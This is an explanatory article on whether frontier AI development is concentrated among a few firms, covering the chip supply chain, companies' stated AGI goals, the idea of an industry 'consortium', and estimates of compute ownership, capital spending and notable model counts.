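# Concentration of frontier AI development and the idea of an industry consortium building AGI

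## The firms, the supply chain and the idea of a consortium

Frontier AI development is the training of artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It takes so much computing power ("compute"), mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that only a few firms can pay for it. Several of those firms aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They compete for customers and staff, but they also hold shares in one another, rent compute to one another and belong to the same industry bodies. Some observers conclude that the industry amounts to one loosely coordinated project to build AGI, while others see a hard race between rivals.

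### The layers of the industry

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, divide the AI industry into five layers (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026, *Global giants in the AI supply chain*). The bottom layer is compute, which covers processors and fast memory chips. Above it are infrastructure (data centres and cloud services), data and the tools for handling it, models, and the applications that people use.

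ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture chips that Nvidia and others design, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make the memory that sits beside the processors. A cloud provider such as Microsoft or Oracle typically fills a data centre with these chips and rents out time on them. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic rents that time, trains a model and sells access to it, either to users of its own app or to companies that build products with it.

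Some layers of the AI supply chain have far more firms than others. Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, counted 1,246 companies producing AI goods or services across 32 economies, but a few firms lead the hardware and cloud layers. *The AI Technology Stack* (2025), a guide from the American economic think tank Equitable Growth, names Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as the leaders in chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud services. It adds that customers find it difficult and costly to switch between the cloud providers.

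| Firm | Main place in the chain | Other activities |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | Networking equipment, software, some models |
| Google (parent company Alphabet) | Cloud services; Gemini models | Its own chips, search, office software |
| Microsoft | Cloud services (Azure) | Copilot assistants, its own chips and models |
| Amazon | Cloud services (AWS) | Its own chips and models, the Alexa assistant |
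| Meta | Models for its social networks | Data centres and chips, mainly for its own use |
| Oracle | Cloud services | Business software |
| OpenAI | GPT models and ChatGPT | Growing compute capacity through partners |
| Anthropic | Claude models | Growing compute capacity through partners |
| SpaceX, with its xAI division | Grok models | Data-centre capacity for other developers |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Cloud services, models and applications | Activity in most other layers |
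| DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Models, many of them free to download and run | Chatbots and paid access to models |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the "hyperscalers", the operators of the largest data centres. Frost and colleagues used a language model to help read two decades of annual filings. They found that the listed American AI giants, including the hyperscalers, worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and in three to four in recent years. The same group took part in nearly 70% of recent deals in the model layer, although that share leaves out investors who make no AI themselves.

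Because of this spread, a company can both supply another and compete with it. Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) describes SpaceX's xAI division as both a direct competitor of Anthropic and a party to one of its compute contracts. The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital counted developers and their backers as single entrants when it named five "finalists" in the race: Microsoft/OpenAI, Amazon/Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

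No Chinese company is on that list. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are similar in breadth to the American giants, but their AI businesses earn far less. *Leading AI companies*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

### AGI as a stated aim

The term AGI spread among researchers who thought their field had aimed too low. Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told the Associated Press that the "G" was a signal to people who still wanted to build a thinking machine. O'Brien (2024), in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*, found no agreement on what would count as AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the term for AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. OpenAI's test is whether systems "outperform humans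 at most economically valuable work". A machine might pass one of these tests and fail the other. A good deal of money depended on the definition at the time, because OpenAI's non-profit board could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft's rights to sell OpenAI's technology covered only pre-AGI technology.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, opposes the race to build AGI. In early 2025, his *Who's Involved?* listed eight companies as having explicitly stated that they intend to build it: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The statements he quotes vary in strength. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke of a long-term vision "to build general intelligence", and Elon Musk called a good AGI the overarching goal of xAI. DeepSeek's engineers wrote of "our shared AGI goals". Eddie Wu of Alibaba said only that he was confident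 better models and more training would bring AGI closer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", and Aguirre concedes that Amodei had not explicitly said he wanted to build it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, defines the company's purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its own successors. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

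OpenAI uses the word AGI freely. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, restated the company's aims in *Built for broad benefit*. They set three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth (Altman and Pachocki, 2026; summarised in Zhao, 2026). They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (quoted in Amir, 2026). In November the company went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but it insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

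It is harder to say whether the large cloud companies are pursuing AGI. Microsoft and Amazon are missing from Aguirre's list, but O'Brien counted AGI among the priorities of their research divisions, and Amazon had by then renamed a senior post "head scientist for AGI". Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025. Nvidia and Oracle, which appear in neither account, sell to the firms pursuing AGI and profit whether or not those firms succeed.

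Such statements show what executives find it useful to announce, partly for recruitment. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who organised a workshop on AGI, told O'Brien that many researchers would choose an employer with that goal and the resources to pursue it over an old-school institute. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, treats AGI as a belief so loosely defined that nobody can refute it. In *The AGI Mythology*, researchers at the AI Now Institute, a critical think tank, object that the promise of imminent AGI tilts public debate towards the firms making it. Even if the statements are taken at face value, a shared goal is weak evidence that the firms are working together, because competitors can have the same goal.

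### How the group formed

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It was one of the first companies to set out explicitly to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014, and Hassabis later said that the sale agreement included "pushing forward research into general AI".

Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, largely to keep a single technology company from controlling AGI. Musk has since called it a counterweight to Google. Within a few years, training larger models cost more than donors would give. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and came to depend on Microsoft, which invested $1 billion and became its cloud provider.

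The next split came when Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. He and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, counts 14 other researchers, including Amodei's sister Daniela, who eventually left OpenAI to join the company. Amodei says the group was convinced that more compute would keep making models better, and that compute alone would not give a model its values. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023, and SpaceX absorbed it in early 2026. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in 2024 and took charge of its superintelligence team.

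The leading developers grew out of a small circle of people who knew one another, which partly explains why they share a vocabulary and a faith in scale. But nearly every new company in this history started because someone did not trust the previous one. The companies have been rivals for at least as long as they have depended on large backers. Anthropic has since also raised money on the stock market. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion.

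### One team, or one project

In July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, responded with a simple version of the consortium idea. In *There's No AI Race*, Romero (2023) read the announcement as a belated admission that the four companies "were always together", in their methods if not their goals. He argued that they cared less about beating one another than about growing side by side, safe from outside threats.

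This is an opinion essay by an outside commentator, and it starts from public evidence: the new forum, two open letters on AI risk, and the industry's preference for talk of "AI safety" over "AI ethics". None of that shows a joint decision about what to build or when. Competitors in many industries form associations to deal with regulators. Romero also granted that the four competed "on a purely business level". That is a large concession, since the companies fight mostly over customers, revenue and computing contracts. Within three years, his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, was grouping the companies differently. *Google Is Winning on Every AI Front* treats Google as a rival well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "deeply convinced on one goal and one trajectory", with Google presumably holding another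 view.

The other version, a satire with a serious point, comes from The Obsoleting Project, an anonymous website styled as a corporate home page. It presents the AI industry as "an industrial consortium" whose member firms keep separate legal identities and brands but share talent, capital, compute and an objective. According to the site, the Project has no central office, its members' spending decisions and public statements set its direction, and enquiries should go to the relevant firm. Its slogan is OpenAI's definition of AGI, almost word for word. The site lists quotations attributed to Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk under the heading "Leadership", and only Altman's mentions AGI.

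The satire states the claim precisely, but it isn't evidence that anyone coordinates. The claim's key word is "share", which can describe ordinary dealings between separate firms. Two firms share compute when one rents it to the other, capital when one buys the other's stock, and talent when one hires away the other's engineers, though hiring them away is closer to competing for resources than pooling them.

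The journalist Garrison Lovely uses the same name in earnest in the book *Obsolete* (2026). In an excerpt published with *Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely describes the Obsoleting Project as an attempt by a tiny group of people, backed by the world's richest organisations, to build machines that produce labour itself. Lovely's argument is based on the scale of the resources and what they are being used for, and doesn't require a secret agreement. Lovely even expects unregulated competition to push the companies into doing only as much safety work as helps them compete.

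### Consortium, cartel, oligopoly, or the same incentives

A consortium is a set of separate organisations that pool resources or coordinate towards a common aim. For example, 14 American chipmakers set up Sematech in 1987, with government support, to improve their manufacturing. It had its own budget and building. A cartel is an agreement among competitors to restrict competition, usually on price or output, as when oil-exporting states set production quotas. An oligopoly is a market with few sellers, where each watches the others and may match their prices or products without any agreement. Firms can also act alike because they respond to the same incentives, even in a market with many sellers, as when thousands of farmers plant more wheat because its price has gone up.

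These differences matter legally. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel conduct, without facts that suggest an agreement, is not enough to sustain a conspiracy claim under the country's main antitrust statute. The labels also imply different speeds of AI development, since a cartel normally restricts output, while the Obsoleting Project's consortium exists to push development ahead.

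Much of what the developers do looks like the farmers' case with higher stakes. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company had loosened its safety commitments because unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The remark, reprinted in The Deep View's *AI's utopian promise masks a race for power*, describes a firm reacting to rivals it cannot hold to the same promises. For the same reason, OpenAI and Anthropic could both automate AI research without communicating with each other. Evidence of an agreement would be different, such as a firm giving up an advantage because it had assurances that the others would do the same.

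Frost and colleagues see "fierce competition" among the giants at present, but they warn, citing research on innovative industries, that many firms leave as such an industry ages and the market becomes more concentrated. OpenAI's leaders also see the firms as being in a race. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they say competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, though one would expect a leading competitor to say this.

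The consortium idea is easier to test in parts:

- Are the inputs concentrated? A few firms could steer the development of AGI only if nobody else had the chips, models and researchers to carry on without them. Heavy concentration would fit an ordinary oligopoly just as well, so it is a necessary condition for the strong version of the idea and far from a sufficient one.
- Are the firms financially tied? Shareholdings, compute contracts and revenue-sharing can give a company reason to want its rival to prosper. How strong a reason depends on the sums, and on whether the investor gets any say in how the rival is run.
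- Do the firms act together? Joint bodies and common appeals count in favour, and lawsuits, price cuts and poached staff count against. The hard cases are those in which companies make the same move at the same time and each had grounds to make it alone.
- Does any of this change the pace of development, or the ability of outsiders to influence it? The answer does not follow from the other three. Rivals who never speak to one another could leave governments and the public with as little say as a consortium would, and firms that did coordinate could use the arrangement to slow down as well as to speed up.

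## Counting chips and capital spending

Compute is the easiest to count of the inputs that a few firms might control, because it consists of physical chips from a handful of suppliers. Neither the companies nor governments publish a full tally, but Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of who owns the chips and, separately, who uses them. The two sets of estimates differ considerably because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute.

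### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers have sold from their reported revenue, using prices from analysts and the press. A newer chip can do the work of several older ones, so Epoch restates the total in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. The ratio is about 2.3 for the TPUv7, an AI chip that Google designs for itself, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

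Epoch next assigns the chips to owners. It credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch divides up that half with the help of analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for instance, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, about twice Meta's share. Epoch then checks the result against each company's capital expenditure, meaning its spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. The analysts' figures gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. If that share had held through 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital expenditure in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch raised the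 share to about 13%.

By this method, Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts all Chinese companies combined at just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. The remaining quarter or so belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, state-backed projects, and businesses and laboratories that buy their own machines. Epoch has no full breakdown of this group.

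Several things could make these numbers inaccurate. A supplier records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so a chip can enter the count months before anyone switches it on. Peak operations are a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a given job. There is little evidence on Oracle, especially for the years before 2025. Epoch AI also uses "ownership" loosely, since outside investors hold part of some data centres. The headline Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024, far fewer than the millions that each big American owner holds.

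The claim that five companies own most of the world's AI compute is better supported than the exact percentage. Nvidia's disclosures imply that the five account for about half of its data-centre sales or somewhat more, and Google's and Amazon's in-house chips add to their share.

Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership share because the data were not final, and later evidence on concentration is mixed. Nvidia said its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the top five. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Google's total TPU capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the new chips may belong to other companies, since Anthropic had planned to buy TPUs outright.

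### Who uses them

The company that owns a chip isn't always the one using it. Google rents out many of its chips, and Meta runs its advertising on chips that could be training models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, for training, and for running their models ("inference"). Each interval contains 90% of the results from a simulation that repeats the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. The two right-hand columns show each median as a percentage of two totals, which matter for the concentration index below.

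| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the five labs' total | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
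| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. xAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two large data centres in Memphis, which Epoch tracks. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a model that divides this power by what each type of chip needs, assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia was then selling. The model includes a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's figures cover cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and the going rental price gives 1.64 million, which is reassuringly close to the 1.74 million in the table because the two methods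 share few inputs.

Anthropic had published no such power figures, so Epoch relies on a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. That estimate may be unreliable because OpenAI is a rival and was trying to impress investors. It also doesn't quite match the spending figures. Anthropic's power was about three-quarters of OpenAI's according to the memo, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, provides a physical check on the estimate's order of magnitude, since it held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

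Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind depends on several guesses. Epoch estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69% were operational, which leaves 3.4 million. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, largely to answer business customers' Gemini requests, and 57% of the other half. Together these make up 46% of the operational total, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Under other plausible assumptions, DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

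Meta's figure is about as rough. Epoch estimates that Meta splits its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommending posts and advertisements. It bases this partly on analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast, and calls the result "pretty rough". Given these uncertainties, OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than DeepMind or much less, while xAI was probably fifth.

### Why the five probably used less than half

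The suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them had been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operational if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30% of the operational total, depending on the delay. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's compute, and if their labs used roughly half of that, they would add about 15%.

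The later medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million. They would be 51% of 12 million, but that figure is a little too high, because a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, which lowers the estimates for their labs. It is also unclear whether to count the compute that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch thought that counting it might add as much as 5 percentage points. The true share is probably under half, but it could be slightly over.

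The rest of the chips ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, biological models, robotics, smaller developers' language models, and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). Epoch notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time, and there were nearly ten million outside the five labs. These chips matter to the consortium idea because there were enough of them for a sixth or seventh large developer, even though a current frontier model takes far more computing power than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Such a developer would still need the money to gather enough chips in a few places, and people who know how to use them.

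The share has probably risen since. The world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled, and Epoch thought Anthropic's was growing even faster. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 or 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026.

### The concentration index depends on the market

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. In an example on the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20% has an HHI of 2,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when one firm pulls ahead, even if the number of firms stays the same.

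American regulators now call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index in such a market by more than 100 points. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500, and the 2023 revision lowered it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The second Trump administration kept that revision, according to the Global Legal Post.

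Suppose first that the five labs are the whole market for frontier compute. Their shares of the five-lab total give

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200.

That is highly concentrated by today's standard, though it would have fallen short of the 2010 line. Now suppose that the market is all operational AI compute, some 16 million H100-equivalents. The same five labs, with the same chips, contribute

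10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325.

The other users would add something to this, but one of them would need about 38% of the world's compute for the index to reach 1,800.

The first result is less informative than it looks, because any market with only five firms counts as highly concentrated, however the chips are divided. Five firms of equal size have an index of 2,000, and any inequality raises it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch chose these five partly because its staff know the American industry better, and that the leading Chinese labs would also belong in a list of developers that compete at the frontier with fewer resources. Adding them would lower the index a little.

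The case against a hypothetical merger of Meta's lab and xAI would depend on which chips are counted in the market. The merger would raise the index by twice the product of the two labs' shares. In the five-lab market, that is about 330 points, more than enough for the presumption of illegality. In the wider market, the increase is under 50 points, and the overall index would be far below the threshold.

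Measured by ownership, concentration falls in between. Google's 25% share contributes 625 points, and Meta's share of roughly 10% adds another 100. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split the hyperscalers' remaining 36% evenly, they would add about 430, bringing the total for the five companies to about 1,150. An uneven split would raise it. The Department of Justice considers a market with 1,000 to 1,800 points moderately concentrated.

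The right market definition depends on how easily compute can move from one use to another. Meta shifted chips and money towards frontier models in 2025, which supports the wider definition. But there is also a case for a narrower one, because a hospital's or car maker's cluster is less likely to be used to train the next frontier model. A court would also want shares of sales, since a firm's use of compute doesn't show how much it sells. The index is also calculated as if every firm were independent, so it doesn't account for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

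### Capital expenditure

The companies' accounts are more reliable than chip estimates. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses third-quarter results to put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in three months, 84% more than a year earlier. The table's 2025 figures are Epoch's approximations from company reports. Epoch gives no total for Amazon but ranks it above Microsoft.

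| Company | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over $110bn | $78.7bn | $220bn |
| Google (Alphabet) | about $90bn | $51.4bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | about $110bn | $45.2bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $72bn | $34.9bn | $135–145bn |

That quarter's spending was 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. If their spending grew at Epoch's rate for the hyperscalers, around 70% a year, the 2025 total would be above $400 billion. For 2026 the companies forecast a combined $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion when the year began. The four companies' totals exclude Oracle, which spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, roughly five times its 2023 level.

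Microsoft has trimmed its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late with capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A cartel would normally restrict capacity, but these companies are expanding it. Their spending would look much the same whether they were racing each other to AGI or building it together, so we can't tell from it which they are doing.

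Capital spending does show which companies can afford to take part, and it is starting to strain even the largest. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left over after investment, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion. For Amazon, Google and Meta, it was negative in the third quarter. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page had projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around that quarter. Companies whose spending exceeds their operating cash flow have to borrow, sell shares or find partners, which gives outside investors some say in how long the build-out continues.

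Capital spending can also understate the build-out. Meta owns only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even that 20% will appear in Meta's reported capital spending.

### How much of it is for frontier models

No company reports how much of its capital spending buys AI compute, and some of the money clearly goes elsewhere. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the group's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, or about 65%, and much of the remainder pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Google spent 35% of its technical infrastructure money on data centres and 65% on servers and networking equipment, and the servers also run search and advertising. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some hyperscaler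 spending secures future capacity through leases and power contracts, or maintains existing systems, and so buys no additional compute today.

Epoch roughly estimates that at the end of 2025 DeepMind used a little under half of Google's operational compute, and Meta's lab used about half of Meta's. Early that year, Meta had said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business rather than generative AI, but it changed this plan later in the year. Amazon and Microsoft have their own labs, which are apparently much smaller, but they also rent compute to Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of their spending supports their customers' frontier models. Fitzgerald tallies mentions of superintelligence in the companies' results and found none for Amazon or Google in the third quarter. Those two companies justify the expense to shareholders with cloud revenue.

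The labs' own bills are a closer measure of frontier spending. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the figure would reach about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic paid $433 million in 2023, then reportedly $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

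Anthropic's latest jump in spending overstates how much compute it gained. Its amended share-sale filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes $5 billion of the quarter's costs to short-term contracts that were significantly more expensive than its multi-year ones, so about half of the bill went to compute bought at a premium. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Its purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after the quarter ended, total about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the price of short-term compute helps explain the size of these commitments.

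If Anthropic's fourth quarter resembles its third, the two labs will have spent around $80 billion on compute in 2026, about a ninth of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure. The comparison is loose because cloud companies pay for chips upfront and recover the cost in rent over several years. The labs' bills in any one year are therefore well below what cloud companies spend that year on building capacity for them. The $80 billion also excludes Google's and Meta's own labs.

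The labs also don't use all of their compute to make better models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving its roughly one billion users. Epoch's earlier work found that in 2024, most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments, and a smaller part went to the final training runs for released models.

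## Counting models, papers and researchers

A company can own many chips and do little original research with them, so papers, finished models and researchers are also worth counting. Those counts go back much further than the chip estimates and show industry pulling away from universities long before ChatGPT, but they are a poor guide to which companies lead today.

### Universities and firms

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed studied how AI research changed after 2012, when graphics chips turned out to be unexpectedly useful for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Their sample was 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, according to the survey *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022). They found that large technology firms and elite universities were gaining ground while hundreds of lower-ranked universities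 were being crowded out. They called this gap a "compute divide" and, based on an automated analysis of the papers' text, attributed part of it to uneven access to compute.

In that account, a rich university was on the same side of the divide as Google. Other measures from the period show firms ahead of universities in general:

- Firms' share of the ten largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.
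- Across 20 standard tests of AI performance, firms had the best model 62% of the time before 2017, either alone or with a university partner. From 2020 the figure was 91%.
- About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020.
- Papers changed least. In 2000, 22% of papers at the leading conferences had an author from industry, and by 2020 it was 38%.

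These figures count all companies together as "industry", so they don't show whether the work comes from five companies or five hundred. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compares individual companies and describes a diverse group of firms, with Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the main measures.

### Who makes the notable models

For more recent years, the usual source is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its model counts come from Epoch AI's list of "notable" models. Firms produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Firms and universities together produced five more, and universities produced just one without a partner from another sector. American organisations had a part in 50 of the models and Chinese organisations in 30.

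| Organisation | Notable models in 2025 | Notable models, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 59 |
| Google | 12 | 191 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 13 |
| xAI | 5 | outside the top 20 |
| Tsinghua University | 4 | 26 |
| Meta | 3 | 86 |
| Microsoft | outside the top 20 | 42 |
| Stanford University | outside the top 20 | 26 |

The five developers whose compute Epoch has estimated (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) account for 46 of the 95, or just under half. If each model counts as one unit of output, the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025 give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of

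(19² + 12² + 11² + 7² + 5² + …) ÷ 95² × 10,000 ≈ 890.

That is below the 1,000-point threshold for moderate concentration, and well below the roughly 2,200 for compute among the five labs. The calculation is rough because a joint model can count for more than one organisation.

Counting every model equally understates the importance of labs that release a few very capable ones, so these counts don't show that frontier AI is open to many competitors. Anthropic's model count since 2014 is the same as Baidu's and two below that of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, yet investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026.

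### How a model becomes notable

The results also depend on how Epoch chooses its models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time at a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised test
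- historical significance on a similar level
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that it is as notable as the others

The cost rule favours firms because a company can get a model onto the list by spending enough on it. The threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. If that model cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million, more than most university groups could spend on one training run. The citation rule used to be easier to meet. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set it at 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI's main database page still gives that number. A stricter citation rule probably hurts universities more, since their models seldom qualify on cost or users. Epoch also says that its coverage is best for language and vision models and likely worse in specialised fields such as audio generation. These rules and gaps in coverage may somewhat inflate industry's 92% share.

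Other counting choices hide concentration among the firms. GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model from Google DeepMind, counts as much as a general-purpose model that cost far more to train. When a firm releases several versions of a model, Epoch prefers the one that used the most compute, but it can list the others if they are also notable. A firm with many product lines can therefore have more entries than one that concentrates on a single system.

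Epoch AI has a narrower category, "frontier models", for those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. This category is more relevant to the consortium idea, but the models' developers often don't disclose their compute. Epoch grades its estimates by reliability, and a "speculative" one may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

### What the labs have stopped publishing

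In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Such omissions have since become normal. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released several of the most resource-intensive models without stating their parameter counts, training data size or training time. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years only because the frontier labs stopped reporting theirs.

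Developers have also become less open with training code. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as with none. In 2025, developers withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. The most common form of release that year was access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model but not download it. The labs still publish safety research and long reports on how their models behave, but most of what they withhold is what a competitor would need to build the same model.

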